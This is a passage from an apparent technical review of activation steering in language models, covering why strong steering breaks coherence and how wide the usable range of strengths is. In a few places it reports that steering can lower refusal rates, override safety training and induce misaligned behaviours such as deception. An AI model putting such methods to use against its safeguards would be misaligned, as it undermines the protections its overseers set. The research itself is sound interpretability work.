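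Later layers may also damp small pushes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, changed the activation of the last token near the start of GPT-2 small and measured the effect at the end of the network. They found a plateau around real activations, within which changes had little effect on the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, report that moving an activation gradually from its value on one text to its value on another can leave the later layers almost unchanged for most of the way, with an abrupt change somewhere in the middle. According to a later summary, also titled *Activation Plateaus*, the effect is stronger when more layers lie between the change and the measurement, and in GPT-2 the feed-forward parts are mainly responsible.

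Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found the same combination of insensitive regions and highly sensitive boundaries in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. The regions were more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. Their preliminary experiments in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* covered models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If the trend continues, larger models may need a larger perturbation before their output changes, and may then change more abruptly, but these experiments did not test steering vectors.

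The effect of steering depends on the direction of the change to the activations as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, rotations towards differences of means for wealth and gender produced a larger response than rotations towards random directions. By one measure, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. This helps explain why Raj's random vectors had so little effect at the same relative strength as working steering vectors.

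The same experiments also compared single directions with mixtures of two. Across six models, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture had to be larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. The difference was small. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical result implies that an even mixture of two difference-of-means directions must be about 5% larger if the model is equally sensitive to both. Random directions showed almost no such difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as a sign that models correct small errors while preserving meaningful signals, though they accept that plateaus could come from something else, such as a general robustness learned in training.

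*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports the error-correction view. It reports that natural activations occupy separate basins, while synthetic activations generally share one. The basins are divided by barriers, where the layers drive activations apart. The barrier height between two activations distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If this is right, later layers would partly undo a steering push that kept an activation inside its basin and amplify one that moved it across a barrier.

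It is less clear how much damping affects ordinary steering. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) measured the response to extremely small changes and found that, from layer 3 onwards, outputs were more sensitive to changes along differences between real activations than to changes in random directions. A steering vector made from such differences may therefore be damped less than most changes. Strong damping should also make the log-odds stay flat at first and then jump, whereas Bigelow and colleagues found an approximately straight line through zero. However, their line describes averages over many questions, which could hide jumps at different strengths for different questions. Damping is most plausible for steering in early layers, because many later layers can still reduce the change. The delay between a shift in probability and a visible change in the text occurs whichever layer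 is steered.

### What the theory leaves out

In the simplified model, the steering vector acts directly on the token scores, so each token has the same *M* in every context. Steerability therefore equals the difference between the two answers' *M* values, whatever the prompt. The theory can explain why prompts need different coefficients, since their starting probabilities differ, but it cannot explain anti-steerable inputs, where the same vector pushes in the wrong direction.

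Because the theory has no layers, it also gives no guidance on where to steer. In a real transformer, the layers after the intervention process the added vector before it reaches the output matrix, and their effect on it depends on where it was added. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) illustrates this problem with a quantity close to *M*, computed by passing a steering vector directly through the final normalisation and output matrix. Some concepts were present in the residual stream at layers where this calculation did not link them to the right output tokens, and steering there had no effect. Steering for those concepts worked only from later layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model and layer 13 in an OLMo model. Bigelow and colleagues, whose equation also has no layers, found that steering typically worked in only one layer or a few.

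## Why strong steering produces incoherent text

In the simplified model, strong steering narrows the vocabulary until only the tokens with the highest log-odds remain. Real models also produce broken grammar, stray punctuation and text unrelated to the prompt. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may operate at once.

### Normalisation and the loss of the prompt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens in a real transformer when the user adds the same vector at every token and the coefficient grows without limit. Each later attention or feed-forward part reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The length of that copy stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes, so the updates that these parts add stay bounded too. Let **R**(α) be the sum of those later updates. The final token scores are

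$$\mathbf{y}(\alpha) = \mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{LN}\bigl(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{R}(\alpha)\bigr) \;\to\; \mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{LN}(\pm\mathbf{v})$$

where LN is the final normalisation, **W** is the output matrix, and the sign is that of α. Only α**v** keeps growing. When the final normalisation scales the sum back down, **h** and **R**(α) shrink towards nothing, and with them everything the model knew about the prompt.

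Suppose two prompts have activations of equal length, perpendicular to each other and to the steering vector. Steering raises the cosine of the angle between them from 0 to η²/(1 + η²), where η is the relative strength. The cosine is 0.5 at a relative strength of 1, 0.9 at 3 and 0.99 at 10. At 10, the later layers receive almost the same input for both prompts.

If the user also steers every generated token, the same argument applies at each new position, so the model has the same next-token distribution whatever it has just written. If it always picks the most probable token, it keeps repeating that token. If it samples, each token is an independent draw from that distribution. With probabilities of 0.6 for "joy", 0.3 for "happiness" and 0.1 for "laughter", two neighbouring tokens are identical 46% of the time. The text also lacks grammar, because grammar requires each token to depend on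 the ones before it.

The same result explains why damage levels off. Once the distribution stops changing, raising α further has no effect on the cross-entropy on a given text. The cross-entropy also stays finite, because normalised scores are finite and every token keeps some probability. The simplified model has no normalisation, so in the joy example the gap between the scores of "ecstatic" and "tired" would widen by 4 for every unit of α, and the cross-entropy on "tired" would grow without limit. In real models, cross-entropy levelled off at large strengths, as the proof implies.

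However, the limit describes the output at very high strengths better than it describes how incoherence begins. At α = 200, the most probable tokens for an apathy vector included "okay", "yeah" and "whatnot", but text can break down at much lower strengths. In the concept tests described above, punctuation sometimes dominated the output at middle strengths, and concept words replaced it as α rose further. The model has not reached the limit at those middle strengths, so something else must explain the punctuation.

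### Activations unlike those seen in training

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the damage to activations that the later layers never learned to handle. They assume that activations on ordinary text lie on or near a manifold, a small curved region of the whole activation space. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves that region. They also assume that validity, meaning how reliably the later layers can decode an activation, falls with distance from the manifold. For positive coefficients, they model the average validity as

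$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here α<sub>+</sub> is the coefficient at which the line meets the manifold, *L* sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and *p* sets how quickly validity then drops. Negative coefficients have separate values for these three parameters.

Two equations connect validity to behaviour. Preference is the model's leaning towards the target answer, and utility is its ability to produce a valid answer of either kind:

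$$\text{preference log-odds} = (a\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + b$$

$$\text{utility log-odds} = \beta_u\,D_u(\alpha) + b_u$$

The remaining letters are constants to fit, and *D<sub>u</sub>* has the same form as *D* with its own values. Utility has no term that grows with α because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the direction for utility. An invented example with α<sub>+</sub> = 0, *L* = 16, *p* = 1, *a* = 1, β = *b* = 0, β<sub>u</sub> = 6 and *b<sub>u</sub>* = −4 gives these values:

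| α | Validity | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 | −2.80 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −3.65 |

The model's preference for the target at first rises almost linearly with the steering coefficient, as Bigelow and colleagues found, then peaks and falls. Raising the coefficient from 4 to 8 makes the model less useful and weakens its preference for the target. With *p* = 0.5, preference would level off instead of falling.

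Xu and colleagues fitted the equations to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, prompts about power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. For difference-of-means vectors, R², the share of variation that a curve accounts for, was between 0.95 and 0.99. When they fitted the curves on training questions and applied them to new ones, R² was at least 0.75 in ten of twelve cases. Both exceptions were on psychopathy. R² was 0.37 for utility in Qwen and −0.14 for preference in Gemma, where the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average.

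These fits are good evidence for the shape of the decline but weak evidence for a manifold. Xu and colleagues never measure how far an activation is from the manifold. They infer that distance from the same decline the distance is supposed to explain. The equations also have eight or nine adjustable constants, enough to fit most smooth curves that rise and fall. In some cases utility increased slightly under weak steering, and they suggest that the unsteered activations may already have been slightly off the manifold. Without a separate measurement of distance, the account can explain either an increase or a decrease in utility.

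They also measure utility narrowly, as the total probability that the model gives to two prewritten answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. Any probability the model gives to a fluent answer in different words lowers this measure. They found the same curves when they scaled a change to the model's weights instead of adding a vector, so the decline isn't unique to activation steering.

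The paper's practical result is a method for training steering vectors that rewards preference and keeps both prewritten answers probable. On AxBench with Gemma, the trained vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for difference-of-means vectors. This shows that a better vector can reduce the trade-off, but it doesn't test the manifold account, because the training never uses a manifold.

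### Length and direction

Adding a steering vector usually increases an activation's length as well as changing its direction. Some methods, including Angular Steering, keep the original length to try to keep the text fluent. If the extra length caused the incoherence, these methods should produce more coherent text than vector addition for the same change in direction.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on their seven models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered three-quarters of the way through each network at matched doses of γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, where γ is the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector. They measured damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

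One comparison gave every token its own coefficient, so that each token reached exactly the same γ. It then either left the activation at its new length or shrank it back to its original length, keeping the direction the same. The two versions performed similarly at low doses, but at high doses the version with the original length had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy. Making the activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7, while the scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

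But when all tokens shared one coefficient, as in ordinary steering, shrinking the activations back to their original lengths made little difference. Rotating every activation by a fixed angle also preserves length, yet at high doses it produced much higher perplexity than adding a vector and shrinking the result. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that preserving length doesn't by itself explain stability, and that how a method spreads the change over tokens also matters. It remains unclear why restoring the length did so much more harm with individual coefficients than with a shared one.

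They attribute the benefit of extra length to the room it leaves for information other than the target concept. If an activation of length 100 is perpendicular to the steering vector, reaching γ = 0.7 requires adding a vector of length 98, which makes the activation 140 long and leaves its original content intact. Shrinking the activation back to 100 also shrinks the original content, to 71. The next part of the model receives the same input in both cases, because RMSNorm removes length, but the update it adds is larger relative to the original content when that content has been shrunk. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments measured only its supposed effect.

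In another test, they held both γ and length constant and changed the rest of the activation. Perplexity rose and MMLU accuracy generally fell as the change grew. Random changes did the least harm, and changes along the directions in which activations vary most did the most. Two interventions with the same γ and length can therefore do different amounts of damage.

### Side effects in other directions

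A steering vector is rarely perpendicular to every other concept. If another concept's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it, adding a vector of length 20 also adds 6 units of that concept. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along non-target directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbf{f}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{h}))^2\bigr] = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{h})^\top\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{h})$$

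**h** is the original activation, **x** is the steered one, and **f** is a non-target direction. The matrix **Σ** sets the penalty for changing the activation in each direction. Because nobody can list every concept, the researchers estimate **Σ** from ordinary activations. This estimate penalizes changes more heavily in directions where activations are usually large.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between average collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is limited evidence that collateral damage lowers accuracy, because any quantity that grows with steering strength would tend to correlate with lost accuracy. A better test compares interventions that have the same alignment with the target. Nguyen and colleagues report that, at the same alignment, choosing the steered activation with the least collateral damage steered more successfully than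 an ordinary rotation and preserved performance.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) looks instead for directions that the later layers amplify. Its loss is the surprisal of a token that would begin the desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature along a direction is λ, moving a distance *s* along it contributes ½λ*s*² to the change in loss. A step of 0.2 contributes 2 where λ is 100, but only 0.02 where λ is 1.

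The directions with the greatest curvature, called sharp directions, are mostly those in which the later layers turn a small change in activation into a large change in token scores. Azizi and colleagues argue that this amplification has unpredictable effects on behaviour because it varies erratically between inputs. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature they found was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

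Their remedy is to estimate the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along them:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{cleaned}} = \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{v}$$

where **P** projects a vector onto the sharp directions. The removed part typically accounts for 1% to 5% of the squared length of **v**. Lengths don't add up the way squared lengths do, so this part is between 10% and 22% as long as **v**. The cleaned vector still points almost the same way, with a cosine above 0.97.

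Azizi and colleagues compared the CAA and cleaned vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, generating 50 completions per condition. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions. At layer 13 of Mistral, cleaning the vector raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1. The gains were largest for refusing harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of these requests without steering, 36% to 44% with CAA vectors meant to increase refusal, and 88% to 98% with the cleaned vectors. Reversing the CAA vector was less effective than cleaning it, so the vector's sign was not the only problem.

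A higher score on these measures of behaviour doesn't guarantee coherent text. The most direct evidence on coherence comes from steering along the sharp part alone. On refusal at a coefficient of 5, 70% to 100% of completions were incoherent. But the sharp part had first been stretched to the length of the full vector. In one Llama condition it made up 2.6% of the squared length, so it became about six times as long. The experiment shows that sharp directions can make text incoherent at full strength. It is less certain whether the small sharp part of an ordinary steering vector causes the incoherence seen when steering with the whole vector.

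The two accounts also disagree about which directions are harmful to change. Nguyen and colleagues penalise changes along directions where ordinary activations are large, and the perturbation test by Aparin and Gaintseva supports a similar choice. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 along which activations vary most, in one layer of Qwen, and found no more overlap than between two random sets. Both kinds could matter, but a method that limits changes along one kind will not necessarily limit them along the other.

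### Damaged text becomes context

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so a bad token affects the ones that follow. Suppose steering makes the model write a stray hyphen in the middle of a sentence. The sentence is now harder to continue well, and a second mistake makes the context stranger still. Repetition can build up in the same way, because language models tend to continue patterns already in the text.

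Azizi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions at each position in the generated text, for 30 prompts at a coefficient of 3. In Qwen, the divergence roughly doubled over the sequence with the CAA vector and grew more slowly with the cleaned vector. In a middle layer of Mistral, it grew by a factor of 3.8 over 100 tokens with CAA and 2.5 after cleaning. In Llama, cleaning reduced the divergence to between a quarter and a third of its level with CAA.

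Feedback would make the divergence grow, but so could steering every token, because later positions attend to more and more steered activations. That effect could build up even if the text itself were perfect. A researcher could separate the two causes by having the steered model read well-written text of the same length and checking whether the divergence still grew.

Standard damage tests can also miss errors that build up when the model conditions on its own output. Cross-entropy and perplexity are measured on real text, so the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text rather than its own output. A coefficient that raises cross-entropy only slightly can therefore do much more damage in a long answer.

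### A threshold or a steep decline

Users often find that one coefficient gives good text and the next gives nonsense, but averaged measurements look smoother. Xu and colleagues found that utility peaked near a coefficient of zero, declined gradually and then stabilised. The cross-entropy curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed no obvious jump.

Small errors that accumulate over an answer could reconcile the two. In the invented example below, each one-unit increase in the coefficient triples the chance that a token derails the text, and the model never recovers.

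| Coefficient | Chance of derailment per token | Intact answers of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.09% | 84% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 58% |
| 8 | 0.81% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.43% | 1% |

Nothing special happens to the model at any coefficient in this table, but a user who tried only 5 and 9 would see almost all the answers turn from good to bad. Similarly, Aparin and Gaintseva's study tested only four doses, so it can show that damage is much greater at 0.7 than at 0.3, but not how suddenly it increases between them.

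Coarse scoring can also make a gradual decline in coherence look sudden. AxBench's judge scores fluency from 0 to 2. If it gives only whole numbers, text that gets slightly worse with every increase in α may keep a score of 2 for several settings and then drop to 1. With a yes-or-no judgement of coherence, the only possible drop is from yes to no, so any decline it registers will seem to cross a threshold.

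Smooth averages don't rule out real thresholds, though, because the outputs for individual prompts may collapse abruptly at different coefficients. An answer can change suddenly because the model always picks the most probable token, or because steering crosses a sharp boundary of one of the activation plateaus described earlier. Xu and colleagues' curves cover whole datasets and measure the probability of prewritten answers, which leaves out the effect of generated tokens on later ones, so they provide little evidence about how a single generated answer breaks down.

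Testing more closely spaced coefficients on individual prompts would help settle the question, especially if log-probabilities on fixed text were measured alongside judged samples. If the log-probabilities jumped between very close coefficients, the model itself would have a threshold. If only the judged samples jumped, the cause would more likely be sampling, feedback or the scoring scale. The present evidence favours a steep decline on average, though abrupt changes are possible on particular prompts.

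On that view, the apparent breaking point also depends on how much text the model writes. At a coefficient of 7 in the example, 95% of 20-token answers would be intact, but only 58% of 200-token answers and 7% of 1,000-token answers. A coefficient that passes a test on short completions may therefore be too strong for long ones.

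## How wide the usable range of strengths is

In May 2024, Anthropic clamped an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the resulting model, Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. The model kept bringing up the bridge. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to do the same with an open model and the Eiffel Tower, and found only a narrow range of strengths between too weak and too strong.

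### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 15 of 32, where only one latent in a public SAE clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower. The latent's highest value on a large sample of text was 4.77, and Louapre added its direction at length 1.

On the prompt "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model claim to be a large metal structure, and a coefficient of 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect beyond a possible hint of French food and culture, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Neither coefficient worked on both prompts. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted could explain why the business prompt needs more steering, since the model may be less likely to mention the tower there before steering. It doesn't explain why the text breaks down at a lower coefficient on "Who are you?".

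To choose a range for a wider search, Louapre measured activation lengths on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*. The average length at each layer was close to the layer's number, so *r* is about 15 at layer 15 and a coefficient of 15 gives a relative strength of about 1. Louapre then tested coefficients up to about 14 on 50 general instructions, with answers of up to 256 tokens. Following AxBench's scoring scheme, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The harmonic mean combines the three:

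$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

*H* is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an answer can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the tower. The sweep had three regions:

| Coefficient | Relative strength | Concept score | Fluency and instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | About 0 | Close to 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Rises | Fall steeply |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Falls | Fall towards 0 |

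The threshold was between 7 and 9, about half the length of the residual stream. The best coefficient was 8.5, with scores of about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction-following and 1.0 for fluency. At the highest strengths, the model produced strings such as "E E E E E".

The sweep is good evidence for a narrow usable range, but it can't reliably separate 8.5 from neighbouring strengths. By the significance formula Louapre uses, two averages must differ by about 0.14 standard deviations with 400 answers each, or about 0.39 with 50 answers each, before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

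Louapre next tested a strength of 8.5 on 400 instructions, with answers of up to 512 tokens, against an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The harmonic mean averaged 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with the prompt. Steered answers averaged 1.03 for the concept and 1.35 for instruction-following. Their fluency averaged 0.78, compared with 1.55 for prompted answers. Steered answers were less fluent than in the sweep, which is consistent with damage accumulating over longer answers, although the prompts also differed.

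The average scores make the steered model look more usable than it was. Their harmonic mean is about 1.0, more than twice the reported average *H* of 0.44, because *H* is calculated for each answer before averaging, and many answers did well on one score but got zero on another. With whole-number scores, the lowest *H* above zero is 1, so an average of 0.44 means that even at the best coefficient, at least 56% of the answers got zero on at least one score.

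### Clamping, sampling and extra latents

Louapre then kept the coefficient unchanged and clamped the latent at 8.5, which raised the concept score without harming fluency or instruction-following. AxBench had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models. Louapre suggests that clamping may prevent excessive activation on tokens where the latent is already active, or may counteract other latents that suppress the concept, but did not test either explanation.

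The sampling method also matters, because a coefficient that is too strong under one method can be acceptable under another. Louapre lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, which favours the most probable tokens, and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens already in the text less likely. Repetition fell and fluency improved, without lowering the concept score. Louapre changed both settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped.

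Steering with several latents helped less. Louapre had found 19 candidate latents for the tower across seven layers and tried combinations of two and then eight from the middle layers. Testing every combination of ten coefficients for eight latents would require 100 million tests, so Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next combination. Fluency and instruction-following improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the harmonic mean barely rose. The latents may have been redundant, since several texts were among the strongest examples for both the layer 15 and layer 19 latents. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

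### Anthropic's larger coefficients

Louapre's best coefficient for the Eiffel Tower latent was 1.8 times the latent's maximum activation. According to Louapre, Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet used 5 to 10 times the maximum. For the Eiffel Tower latent, that would mean coefficients of about 24 to 48 and relative strengths of about 1.6 to 3.2. In Louapre's trials, coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

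Nobody has explained the discrepancy. Claude 3 Sonnet was a much larger model, and Anthropic may have picked an unusually suitable latent. The same multiple of a latent's maximum could also be a different relative strength in each model. The Eiffel Tower latent's maximum is about 32% of the stream's length at layer 15. If the bridge latent's maximum was only 6% of the length in Claude, ten times the maximum would be a relative strength of 0.6, close to Louapre's best setting of 0.57. Checking this would require activation lengths from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose architecture Anthropic never made public. The 2024 figures are therefore not a guide to choosing a coefficient for another model.

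### Fifty behaviours

Louapre found this rise and fall with SAE latents for landmarks, and Bas and Novak found it with difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours. These comprise personas such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits, and impressions of public figures. As they raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, trait scores rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. For most personas the overall slope was negative, which suggests that most of the coefficients they tested were past the peak. A minority of behaviours, mainly those involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

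Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout and approached zero at large coefficients, but the answers in Louapre's experiments stayed almost normal up to a coefficient of 5. This may be because the coefficients are scaled differently. With a raw difference of means, a coefficient of 1 can already change the activations substantially, so a grid that starts at 1 could miss the harmless range.

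Which behaviours have the widest range is less clear. In describing their curves, Bas and Novak report the highest peaks for personas and formatting, lower peaks that fade earlier for personality traits and misaligned behaviours, and the worst results for public figures. But in their comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. This conflict might come from how they selected coefficients for each comparison. They also tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples predicted a higher trait score, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) across the 50 behaviours.

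The amount of training data did affect the usable range. Bas and Novak built vectors from different numbers of examples and tested each at coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors built from few examples performed best at a low coefficient. With more examples, performance kept improving at higher coefficients, and the text collapsed at a higher coefficient too. The paper shows the curves for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so the size of the effect for other behaviours is uncertain.

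A plausible reason is that averaging over more pairs reduces noise. Suppose the consistent difference between positive and negative examples has length 3, and each pair adds random noise of length 12 in other directions. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so nine pairs leave noise of length 4 and a steering vector of length 5. With 900 pairs, the noise has length 0.4 and the vector has length of about 3.03. Both vectors contain the same 3 units of the behaviour. If text collapses when the added vector reaches length 30, the noisy vector reaches that length at a coefficient of 6, which adds 18 units of the behaviour, and the cleaner one reaches it at 9.9, which adds almost 30. Bas and Novak found that the raw difference shrank as they added examples, as this explanation predicts.

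### Summaries and lost coherence

A steered answer can be fluent and on target but wrong. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied summaries, which they could compare with reference summaries and the source text. They steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts for each property and tested coefficients from −5 to 5, but none between 2 and 5.

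Weak steering had modest effects. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment on news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at 2. The score for the target topic rose from 0.14 to 0.16 and 0.25 at the same coefficients. Across the 13 models, quality fell substantially when the coefficient's magnitude exceeded 2.

Toxicity steering had no usable range in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It substantially damaged text quality at strengths above 1, but produced toxic text only at 2 or more. Sentiment steering in the same model left the similarity to reference summaries stable between −1.5 and 1.5. Braun and colleagues attribute the toxicity result to the model's safety training, which steering has to overcome.

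They also describe two stages of failure. In the first, the model invents facts that fit the steering, such as happy events that are not in the article. In the second, it repeats words associated with the steering direction. A summary in the first stage can pass a fluency test even though it is already false. For tasks that depend on accuracy, the usable range therefore ends at a lower strength than fluency suggests.

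Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Adding a suitable instruction to the prompt reduced the strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, a coefficient of 0.5 with such an instruction changed sentiment about as much as 1.5 without it. At high strengths, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so the instruction is most useful for keeping the coefficient low. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving tokens unsteered if their activations already pointed far enough towards the target, which reduced the damage but weakened the effect.

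Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, counted how many answers remained coherent under steering. They steered Qwen3.5-27B at layers 0 to 15 together, on 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark. A judge model scored each response's coherence from 0 to 100. Responses that scored above 50 passed, and a clear refusal could pass too.

| Coefficient | Responses that passed | Mean coherence |
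|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 (100%) | Not stated |
| 2.5 | At least 117 of 313 (37%) | Not stated |
| 3 | 63 of 313 (20%) | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 (1%) | 4.30 |

The figure for 2.5 is a minimum because it is inferred from another result in the paper, which counts only some of the coherent responses. Cao and colleagues also tested a coefficient of 2. They caution that testing five strengths isn't enough to establish a sudden transition, and steering sixteen layers at once makes each increase in the coefficient a larger intervention than it would be at one layer.

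Stronger steering seems mainly to increase the number of ruined answers rather than make every answer slightly worse. At a coefficient of 3, the 63 responses that passed each scored more than 50, but the mean across all 313 was only 26.43, so the other 250 must have averaged less than 21. Most failed responses were therefore well below the pass mark. One of them opened with the same formatting marker four times in a row.

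Coefficients from these studies are on different scales, but the ratio between the top and bottom of a range can be compared across studies, because doubling the length of a steering vector halves both ends. In Louapre's sweep, the concept began to appear at about 5 and was fading above 10, a factor of 2. In the summaries, steering for sentiment had a clear effect at about 1 and reduced quality above 2, a similar factor. Cao and colleagues found that steering went from complete coherence to 80% failure within a factor of 3. A user who tries a few widely spaced coefficients can easily miss ranges this narrow. For example, testing 3, 6 and 12 would have missed the band between 7 and 9 in Louapre's experiment.

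### Why the inverted U is compatible with the S-curve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, a target concept's total probability keeps rising with the coefficient. The judges' scores rise and then fall, which is compatible with the theorem because it concerns only the next token after a fixed context. The judges score complete texts, and a broken text may no longer express the concept even if its tokens are closely related to it.

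The string of E's is a good example. Llama splits "Eiffel" into the tokens "E", "iff" and "el", so steering can make "E" very probable without making the model complete the word. A count of Eiffel-related tokens could then be near its maximum even though the judge finds no mention of the Eiffel Tower.

The combined effect can be written as a product:

$$\text{judged success} = P(\text{intact text}) \times P(\text{concept} \mid \text{intact text})$$

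The first factor falls as steering gets stronger, while the second follows the S-curve. The next table uses the earlier invented example, in which each token has a small chance of derailing the answer, along with invented values for the S-curve.

| Coefficient | Concept, if text is intact | Intact, 200 tokens | Judged success, 200 tokens | Judged success, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
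| 5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The concept column never falls, but judged success peaks at 6 for short answers and at 5 for long ones.

Measured curves support this account. Braun and colleagues found that topic scores rose up to a coefficient of 2 and were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. Toxicity scores did not follow this pattern, because the collapsed text consisted of toxic words that a classifier could still recognise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge gave credit for related words even in nonsense, which helps explain their mostly S-shaped curves. Louapre's judge was also told to ignore grammar and coherence when scoring the concept, but a string of E's contains no recognisable concept. The shape of the curve thus depends on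 what the model repeats after it breaks down and on the judge's instructions.

In Xu and colleagues' equations, strong steering can also reduce the preference between prewritten answers. Measuring that preference involves no generated text, so broken text may not be the whole explanation. If the preference does fall in practice, the simplified theory also leaves out a real loss of control at high strengths.

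### How the score determines the width

The width of the usable range depends on how success is measured. In Louapre's sweep, unsteered answers scored about 0 for the concept and nearly 2 on each of the other two measures, giving an arithmetic mean of roughly 1.3. At 8.5, the best coefficient by harmonic mean, the arithmetic mean of the three average scores was only 1.1, so selecting by arithmetic mean would favour no steering at all. The harmonic mean favours steering because it is zero for any answer that scores 0 for the concept.

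The harmonic mean also gives more weight to answer quality than to the concept, because two of its three components measure quality. These two had a correlation of 0.80 in Louapre's data, and a change that makes answers more fluent usually improves both. That gain can outweigh a loss in the concept score, as happened when Louapre optimised several latents. A user who cares mainly about the concept would accept a higher coefficient than this measure selects.

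The judge's strictness affects the lower end of the range. Louapre found that the judge sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure. A more lenient judge would have detected the concept at lower strengths. Searching for the word "Eiffel" takes less compute, but its correlation with the judge's concept score was only 0.45. At the upper end, a count of repeated three-token sequences was much more informative, correlating at −0.90 with both fluency and instruction-following.

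The usable range also depends on the required success rate. In the invented example, a user who wants at least half of the 200-token answers to succeed can use a coefficient of 6 or 7. If one in six is enough, every coefficient from 4 to 8 qualifies. For 1,000-token answers, no tested coefficient makes at least half of them succeed.

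## How the choice of layer changes the effect

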